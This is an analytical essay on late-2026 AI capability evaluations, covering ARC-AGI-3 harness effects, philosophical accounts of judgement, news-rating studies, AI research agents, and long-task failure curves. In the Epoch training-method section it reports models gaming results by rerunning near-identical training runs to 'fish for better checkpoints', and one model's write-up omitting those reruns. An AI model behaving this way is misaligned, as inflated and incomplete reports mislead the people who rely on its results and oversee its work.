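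With the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had predicted that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. It now accepts that this is true only of brute-force methods. Once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, or more so.

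Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. If people finished private games as often as public ones, each finished game would cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. The foundation also calculated that the electricity to power a brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent a game, but that figure excludes pay for the person's time. The score counts only actions, so these costs don't affect it.

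As it played, Astra kept compact notes on objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it invented for each game. In a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another game, it recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and noted that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

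Astra's later moves very probably depended on its notes, which were its main memory in the standard harness. But writing a rule down doesn't prove that a model uses it, and the foundation doesn't report changing the notes to see whether the moves would change, as researchers did with the Othello model's internal board.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Checking predictions this way is a large part of what critics mean by building a causal model. But the people in the study had no code interpreter, so this test is a poor comparison with human players.

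### Why the harness mattered so much

OpenAI had already found part of the explanation in July, when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past actions and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, which could include the experiments that had revealed the rules.

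OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game whose first level no leading model on the leaderboard had passed. With the new settings, Sol finished all six levels. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game also finished it.

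The provider's harness for Astra has the same two features. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with this harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. If the runs with no reasoning effort really contained no private reasoning, the harness had none to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

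Constantin's headline goes too far, though. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored over 96% on the private ones at every level of effort. With the standard harness, which retains much less, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The model and the harness both made a large difference. Constantin is right that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, was unfair because the two scores came from different harnesses.

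### Does the memory belong to the system?

At launch the foundation refused, with good reason, to count any score that depended on a special harness. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% either way. People had supplied the harness with strategies that suited some games.

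Such strategies are prior knowledge by Chollet's definition. They increase the bottom half of the fraction, like program C's built-in knowledge of the card game, so a score that depends on them deserves less credit. A memory of what has happened so far in the game is different, because the player learned all of it by playing. The human testers could remember why they had made their last move. Anyone who lost that memory after every turn would play badly, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't learn.

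Chollet has come to a similar view. The Decoder reports that he considers a provider's settings fair if the provider didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and makes them available to all its customers. He accepts that this makes comparisons between companies less even, but thinks that is fine if they report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes scores for both harnesses. It still believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard one, which supplies everything needed to solve each game but leaves the model to decide what to write down.

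Some harnesses fall between plain memory and built-in strategy. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13% with the official one. The harness contains no facts about any particular game, but it tells the model how to investigate, which is one of the things ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. Astra did much of this without being told to, which is better evidence that the model itself has the ability.

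If the whole system counts, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, the relevant score is 99.9%, because the provider's harness is part of what OpenAI sells. The standard score still suggests that Astra often failed to write down something it would need later, or couldn't make good use of its notes, which is a weakness more in managing its memory than in working out rules.

It is also shrinking. In the December results that Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. With their providers' harnesses, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%.

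A system can also do well without a leading company's model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using an open-weight model on a single graphics card. It had no training on the test games and learned each one by keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. But Frieder designed the system for this contest, so by Chollet's reasoning some of the credit belongs to Frieder.

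### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It describes Astra's result as a major milestone and real progress towards generalisation, but not as AGI. The games have a narrow format, their rules never change, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each game has a definite goal, though the player has to discover it.

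Few unfamiliar situations outside games are so orderly. Somebody starting a new job may not find out for months whether a decision was right, and colleagues may disagree about what the job is for. They can't undo a mistake by pressing a key. A typical human attempt at one of the games took about seven minutes, while a new employee has to remember what they learn from one week to the next. Astra's success is strong evidence that a model can find hidden rules when it can experiment freely and gets clear feedback, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a job like this.

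The score also counts only the actions within a game, not what Astra learned beforehand. OpenAI may have trained it on large numbers of artificial games, but outsiders can't check. Since the private games were new to Astra and unlike the public ones, it can't simply have memorised solutions. But if it had practised on thousands of similar games, Chollet's formula would give it less credit than a score of 99.9% suggests. The same problem affects the human baseline to a lesser degree, because many of the testers must have played video games.

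The foundation said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. In the spring it presented the low scores as proof that AGI hadn't arrived, and in September it declined to treat a nearly perfect score as proof that it had. These two positions are consistent if learning such games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI, though the foundation could seem to be moving the goalposts. Chollet has long held that AGI will be here when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On that view, each new version of the test is an attempt to find out whether such tasks still exist.

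ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, may not fit that description. Faisal reports that it will test invention, meaning creating new ideas rather than using known ones. Far fewer people could invent something new on demand than can learn a simple game in a few minutes, so a system that failed such a test might still be as good at inventing as most people.

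## Can models judge what matters?

Much of what people do has no clear point of completion, unlike an ARC-AGI-3 game. An editor has to decide whether a story is solid enough to print, and a doctor with six people in the waiting room has to decide whom to see first. Judgement means deciding what matters, what is relevant, and what to believe or do when no rule settles the question. Philosophers have doubted since the 1960s that computers can do this. Much more recent experiments have begun to test it, some by asking models to rate news sources and others by asking them to do research.

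### Reckoning and judgement

In a 2019 talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith divided intelligence into two kinds. Reckoning is the calculation that computers are very good at, and he thought it included deep learning as well as older programs that followed hand-written rules. Judgement is what he thought computers lack. The University of Toronto, where he taught, summarises it as dispassionate, deliberate thinking that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action.

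Suppose a hospital program calculates drug doses at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and somebody types 95 instead of 59. The program returns 950 milligrams, which is correct for the weight entered but too high for the patient. A rule that rejects impossible weights wouldn't catch the error, because plenty of people weigh 95 kilograms. A good nurse would catch it because she checks her answer against the patient rather than the record. She would see that the patient is too thin to weigh 95 kilograms and weigh her again.

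Smith thought this took more than extra data. The nurse has to understand that a record can be wrong about a patient, care whether it is, and hold herself answerable to the facts. In requiring her to care, Smith followed the philosopher John Haugeland, who said the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". She also has to be ready to change her categories, because the world doesn't come sorted into categories. If a form offers only "smoker" and "non-smoker" and the patient gave up last week, she shouldn't just tick the closer option.

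*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a review of his work, describes the related idea that a system can represent something only from a "middle distance", where it is neither directly driven by that thing nor unconnected to it. A sunflower that turns with the sun is too closely coupled to it to represent it, while a person can plan at midnight for the sunrise.

According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Smith's criticism covered every current and proposed form of AI, and he didn't think more computing power would help. He was writing in 2019, before language models became fluent, but their fluency doesn't answer his criticism, because a system can produce excellent text without caring whether it is true.

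### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had reached a similar conclusion much earlier, by thinking about how people acquire skills. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart pointed out that a learner driver changes gear at set speeds, while an experienced driver does it by feel and often can't explain how. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit. Dreyfus's argument against building intelligence out of rules goes roughly like this:

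1. Rules have exceptions, so anyone who applies a rule has to recognise when a situation is an exception.
2. To recognise one by rule, they would need another rule about which facts are relevant, and that rule would have exceptions too.
3. People avoid this regress because, after long practice, they simply see what is relevant.
4. A program made only of rules has nothing that could play this part.

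The argument has held up well against the programs Dreyfus had in mind. It applies less directly to neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone having to write the rules. Dreyfus accepted in 1992 that this met some of his objections, but he still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and had something like a human body.

In 2026 the computer scientist Peter Denning restated the argument from tacit skill. Applied to language models, the argument is that a system that learns from words won't learn know-how that people can't put into words. Yet tacit knowledge can leave traces in text. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", though few could state the rule, and language models have learned to do the same. The argument is stronger for skills that leave few traces, such as a plumber's feel for a tight joint.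 A scientist's sense of when to abandon an experiment may be another such skill, because published papers mostly describe what worked.

### What could be tested

No test of behaviour can settle whether a system cares about being right. But if Smith and Dreyfus are correct, a system that lacks judgement should have trouble with some things that a test can check:

- rejecting information that can't be right, when nobody has asked it to look for errors
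- giving up an approach that isn't working
- treating one fatal flaw as more serious than ten small ones
- recognising good work when nobody has written down the standard

Some evidence already exists on the first of these. The commercial models that Golsefid tested rarely objected to impossible premises in school arithmetic, although they were prompted to give a number.

A system that did all four reliably would have most of what an employer wants from judgement. Smith could still deny that it had judgement, but that lack would be a barrier to AGI only if AGI is defined to require commitment to the world as well as competence in it.

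### Rating the news

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tested whether models can tell reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. They gave six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by fixed criteria such as correction policies and openness about ownership.

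The models were good at spotting unreliable outlets, agreeing with NewsGuard on about 85% to 97% of those it rated unreliable, depending on the model. They were less dependable on outlets it rated reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The test itself may have caused some of these mistakes, since a homepage often doesn't show how a site handles corrections.

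The researchers then gave the models only the web address, without the homepage. GPT's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.77, while Gemini's fell from 0.86 to 0.78. The models evidently knew many of the outlets by reputation and needed to read very little. This counts against the idea that they were weighing up what was on the page. But most people would also call a famous newspaper reliable without opening it, and they wouldn't necessarily be judging badly.

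### Do similar verdicts come from different processes?

Loru and colleagues argue that the models match the experts' verdicts by relying on associations between words, whereas people reason about content and context. They call the resulting danger "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text replaces checking. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) develops this argument into a general theory of how human and machine thinking differ.

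Loru and colleagues put people and a model through the same procedure to compare the two processes. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking each looked at six Italian news sites. They chose five of six criteria and ranked them, then browsed each homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion and said whether it was reliable. The session took 15 to 20 minutes. A team of agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and 27 sites had results from both.

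The participants were about equally likely to call a site reliable whether NewsGuard had rated it reliable or unreliable. Gemini identified all the unreliable sites but also rated many good ones unreliable, including 77% of the sites that people had rated reliable. The verdicts in this experiment were therefore not very similar. The similar verdicts came from the earlier comparison with NewsGuard's staff, who did not go through the procedure.

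People and Gemini both ranked factual accuracy first, but Gemini usually had openness about ownership in its top three, while people often put it last or left it out. People gave more weight than Gemini to manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers look into who owns a site, so on this point Gemini's priorities were closer to the experts' than the participants' were. It is odd to treat this difference as evidence that Gemini, rather than the participants, relied on surface features.

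A ranking is also weak evidence of how a person or model reached a verdict. The paper's other evidence about process is the keywords that models gave to explain their ratings, but these may not be the real reasons. A better test would be to rewrite a dull, accurate homepage in an excitable style, or add falsehoods to a sober one, and see which change alters the verdict.

Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others, which suggests that they relied on style or vocabulary. Loru and colleagues suggest that extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models may mistake political vocabulary for a sign of unreliability. Whatever the cause, this is a practical failure of judgement because it leads to predictable mistakes about reliable outlets.

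In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi makes the much stronger claim that a model cannot form beliefs or check its output against the world. His experiments don't establish this, because only one of the six models tested followed the same procedure as the 50 people. Some current systems do check their output, as GPT-6 Astra did when it tested its predictions in an ARC-AGI-3 game.

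### Two unpublished questions

People rating news sites can at least consult NewsGuard, but researchers often have to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer. This is why AISI listed original insight and hard-to-check tasks among the weaknesses of AI systems.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented processors for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded what the agent wrote.

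The agents handled the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the researchers scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

Both agents went wrong once their first ideas ran into difficulties. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on little evidence, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. That agent still had 110 hours left before its original deadline. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

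The best evidence about the agents' judgement is how they handled criticism. A second AI agent reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues compare the reviews side by side and show that it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. For example, it noticed that the personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied in a way that made the test easy. But it listed such objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper was honest but no longer interesting. They had the information they needed, but they didn't treat it as a reason to start again.

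Two papers are limited evidence. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A software fault wiped the agent's working context 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures, so the original harness is unlikely to have caused them. This time the agent overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

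Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say so in the paper. The authors also disagree about what was wrong with the agents. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see poor judgement or an inability to let go of an idea. "Poor judgement" is a fair description of what the agents did, but it isn't clear from the logs whether one fault or several caused it.

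### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a more definite target. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

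Sol's method produced 35% of the improvement that the human method did, but it made training slower. At similar training times, it produced 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's method produced 2%, according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable wrote in its working that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Kirgis and colleagues found nothing like this, and were surprised by how readily their agents dropped attractive claims that hadn't held up. This may be because Epoch's agents had a number to beat, while theirs could write an honest paper about a failure.

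Lack of ideas can't be the only problem, because newer models that already had information about the human method didn't match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. An experienced researcher might have suspected a mistake in the code before blaming a method known to work.

The human score is a demanding comparison because Epoch chose a published method that had succeeded, and the many human attempts that fail don't get published. If 24 researchers had been given the same task and computing time, most might have fallen short too. The experiment shows that these models couldn't reliably produce a good new method on request, but it doesn't show how much worse they are than a typical researcher.

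### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch has also tested models on its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% on the marking scheme.

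In a second round in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, Hong found weaknesses much like those of Kirgis's agents. The models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

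The same model averaged 82% and failed every task. A report can satisfy most of a marking scheme and still not be fit to publish, for instance because it buries the one finding that matters. Two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre, so work "below the employee standard" can still be as good as work people get paid for. Epoch's staff both set and marked the tasks, and another employer might want different things. Still, these were among the strongest models available, and they showed the same tendencies as models several months older.

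### Choosing experiments better than the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got a very different result in *TasteVal*. They define "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark fixes the problem in advance and measures the other two abilities.

The eight tasks included choosing training data for a language model. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code and reported back. The human experts used the same coding agent, so programming skill made no difference. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. The model or expert choosing the experiments could see a score for each attempt, but the final ranking used separate, hidden data.

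Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. For any score that both reached, the comparison is

$\text{compute multiplier} = \dfrac{\text{processor time the expert needed}}{\text{processor time the model needed}}$

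If the expert took 40 hours and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another has an overall multiplier of √(2 × 0.5) = 1.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks, but even the low end favours the model. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval includes 1, so its lead could be due to chance. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, which don't account for time taken, have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

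Some of the models' advantage may come from not needing sleep rather than from taste. Both people and models could watch an experiment's results as they came in and cancel it at any time, so that it stopped using up the budget, but models could also do this overnight. Each run also had to end within 120 hours of clock time, and models lost none of that time to sleep. Still, it is hard to attribute a multiplier above 2 against the best of several experts entirely to these extra hours.

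### How both results can hold

The studies left different amounts for the agent to decide:

| Study | What the agent received | What it had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A problem and a score for each attempt | Which experiment to run next | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| Epoch, training method | A problem, a score and a strong method to beat | What new idea to try | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
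| Epoch, staff tasks | A piece of work to do | What to include and when it was good enough | No task up to the employee standard |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | What evidence would answer it, and when to start again | 2 and 1 out of 6 |

In TasteVal, a bad idea usually gets a bad score quickly, so an agent will improve by trial and error without having to ask whether the score is worth raising. Kirgis's agents had no such score, so they had to decide whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small, and whether a result would interest anybody. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and that this may overstate progress. AI systems have proved famous conjectures under similar conditions. Mathematicians had already decided that those questions were worth answering, and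 a program could check the proofs.

The age of the models also explains some of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, which is three months older than Opus 5.5, and that is a large gap if efficiency doubles every three months. But age can't explain all of the difference, because the November staff tests used even newer models, which still kept their first attempts and missed key findings.

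Having a fixed score does not guarantee success either, since Epoch's inventors had one and did badly. They had to find something new that improved on an already good method, whereas an agent could do well in TasteVal by combining known techniques sensibly. The difference between working towards a measure and deciding what is worth finding out explains much of the pattern, but inventing a method seems difficult for these models even when someone else has chosen the measure. Nobody has yet run all four kinds of test on one model, with people doing the same tasks under the same limits.

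### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agents do a wide range of research jobs every day, which gives a further check. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often they finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures by how long the work would take a person:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
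|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents this as a surprising weakness in core programming.

This result also fits poorly with any simple theory that models do well where success is easy to check and badly where it takes judgement. Code for running models is fairly easy to check, because one can test whether it returns the right output fast enough. Watching a training run takes some judgement about which odd-looking curve matters. The difficulty of the code probably explains the low figure. Training runs also tend to fail in familiar ways, so an agent that has seen many of them may only need to remember past failures. Judgement about familiar cases seems well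 within models' reach, which fits Dreyfus's account of skill and practice better than his claims about machines.

These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers hold back tasks they expect agents to fail, the figures overstate how good agents are at research as a whole. But if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust agents more, the rise since March understates the improvement.

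The jobs people keep for themselves include most of what Smith would call judgement. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its staff still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This may be because agents do it badly, or because the company isn't willing to let them decide. We can't tell which from success rates on the tasks people delegate.

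## Do models notice their mistakes and learn from experience?

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at recognising that an approach had failed. Some researchers think weaknesses of this kind now matter more than weak reasoning. In their view, models already have most of the concepts and reasoning that general intelligence needs, but lack the ability to monitor and correct their own thinking (metacognition) and to keep learning once deployed (continual learning).

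### Abilities that leave few traces

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) trace these weaknesses to the data that models learn from. Text and images record what people did, but seldom the thinking behind it. A published proof leaves out the attempts its author abandoned, and a finished report doesn't show how its writer realised that the first draft was wrong. The title refers to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but infer from its gravity. Mineault and colleagues similarly infer that people have certain abilities that barely show in the data, because people couldn't get by without them.

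Their list includes metacognition, lifelong learning, emotional intelligence, social and common-sense reasoning, and cognitive flexibility, which is the ability to change strategy when the rules or the feedback change. It also includes abductive reasoning, which means inferring from observations an explanation that nobody had proposed. So they think the kinds of reasoning that are easy to check have advanced furthest, but that reasoning as a whole is still incomplete. Abduction's place on the list has become more doubtful since the paper came out in March 2026, because OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a new construction.

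Their main example is a small programming job. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, for a web page where the user could practise three chess positions, each winnable in one move. None of the models did this reliably. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but the positions were often impossible, for instance with White to move and Black already in check. The page had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stuck to the same approach even after repeated feedback.

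One job and three models from 2025 can't show how common this fault is. Later agents do check their work at least sometimes, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote a program to compare its predictions with events in a game. Among earlier OpenAI models, the reasoning model o1 repeated mistakes less often than GPT-4. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, sorted failed attempts at programming and research tasks by cause. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures also came on harder tasks, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable.

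### What the benchmarks cover

Mineault and colleagues argue that progress is slow on these abilities partly because companies rarely measure them. They collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and sorted them with a scheme adapted from Liu and colleagues:

| Tier | State of AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High capability | Understanding language, recognising faces |
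| 2 | Partial progress | Planning, logical reasoning, working memory |
| 3 | Rarely explored | Flexibility, self-reflection, lifelong learning |

Almost all the benchmarks reached only the second tier. The two clear exceptions were the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and τ²-bench, which tests how well a model cooperates with customers.

This result is close to circular, because the third tier is by definition what AI researchers have rarely explored. GPT-5.2 also did the sorting, although the researchers repeated it 50 times to check whether the labels were stable. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores after the test's release is better evidence that measurement matters.

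The researchers propose three kinds of data that would record more of the thinking:

- **Simulated behaviour.** Researchers would study many people making complicated decisions, build a mathematical model of how they do it, and use that model to generate training examples.
- **Traces of the process.** These include eye movements, mouse movements and recordings of people thinking aloud as they work.
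- **Brain activity recorded during a task.** Existing large collections mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well.

They suggest about 500 hours of brain recordings as a first milestone, possibly from people playing games such as chess or Diplomacy. The model would learn metacognition from the new data through ordinary training, without anyone building it in by hand.

Mineault and colleagues accept that the proposal might not work. It may also be unnecessary where success is easy to score, since reasoning models learned to work step by step without recordings of anyone's thoughts. It could be more useful for tasks such as choosing a research question, which have no simple score to train on.

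### The argument from long tasks

The paper's most quantitative argument is about how success falls as tasks get longer. If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$, so even rare errors make long tasks likely to fail. Metacognition should help people do better than this, since someone who notices a mistake can go back and fix it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has the data for a comparison. It rates each task by how long a skilled person takes and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Call this length $t_{50}$, and call the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time $t_{80}$. With a constant failure rate, success halves with every additional $t_{50}$, so

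$0.8 = 0.5^{\,t_{80}/t_{50}}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \dfrac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \dfrac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$

An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks should therefore complete 80% of those that take a little over three hours. A lower ratio means that success falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as if an agent that survives the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Mineault and colleagues report these ratios:

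| | $t_{80}/t_{50}$ |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 |
| Models since GPT-4 | about 0.2 |
| People | about 0.04 |

Over the same period, the models' $t_{50}$ grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The researchers conclude that models have become much better at the individual steps without gaining people's ability to recover from errors.

The first version of the paper relied on a simpler claim from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. Ord dropped this claim in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. In that analysis, every model's failure rate seemed to decline as tasks went on, though people's seemed to decline faster.

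The shape of the models' curves does seem to be stable. When METR (2026) compared ways of fitting its data, the one that best predicted unseen results gave every model's curve the same steepness. But $t_{50}$ has increased 240-fold, so whatever models lack hasn't stopped them from completing much longer tasks.

### What the human figure means

The human ratio comes from only two data points: people completed half the tasks that took about 90 minutes and a fifth of those that took 16 hours. A curve through these points puts their $t_{80}$ at 0.04 × 90, or about 3.6 minutes. That would mean professionals with several years' experience succeed at five-minute tasks less than 80% of the time, and human cognition is unlikely to be the reason.

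Kwa and colleagues, who collected the human data, call the 90-minute figure artificially low. Their payment scheme gave people a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Because METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human $t_{50}$ of around eight hours. If we replace 90 minutes with eight hours and keep the 16-hour point, the same formula gives a ratio of 0.39, which is higher than the models' ratio and even the constant-rate ratio. The 16-hour point is probably too low as well, so 0.39 isn't a better estimate, but the ratio changes so much that we can't learn much from it about how people and models differ.

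A low ratio isn't always an advantage. Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that, for a given $t_{50}$, a lower ratio means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones.

### Can a curve reveal self-correction?

Even a perfectly measured curve wouldn't show that anyone had recovered from an error. Suppose an agent never corrects itself and fails at a constant rate on every task. On half the tasks its success halves with every 20 hours of length, and on the other half it halves with every 30 minutes. Its overall success is

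$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{-t/20} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{-t/0.5}$

where *t* is in hours. This falls to 80% at about 21 minutes and to 50% at about 118 minutes, so the ratio is 0.18, close to that of real models. The curve flattens because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, and the ones it still completes at greater lengths are mostly easy for it.

Tasks of the same length do differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that if the ratio on METR's type of curve is below a quarter, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

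Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information, because they help to separate hard tasks from bad luck. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task, and for some leading models the rates appeared to rise. But this interpretation is only valid if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be in a short one, which was false in a controlled test. Qwen3-8B had to do a chain of small calculations, each using the previous answer. It got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 attempts when there were only 24, and in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for most of the drop. A second model had a larger drop. So $p^n$ is too simple even for a chain of small calculations, because *p* can fall as *n* grows.

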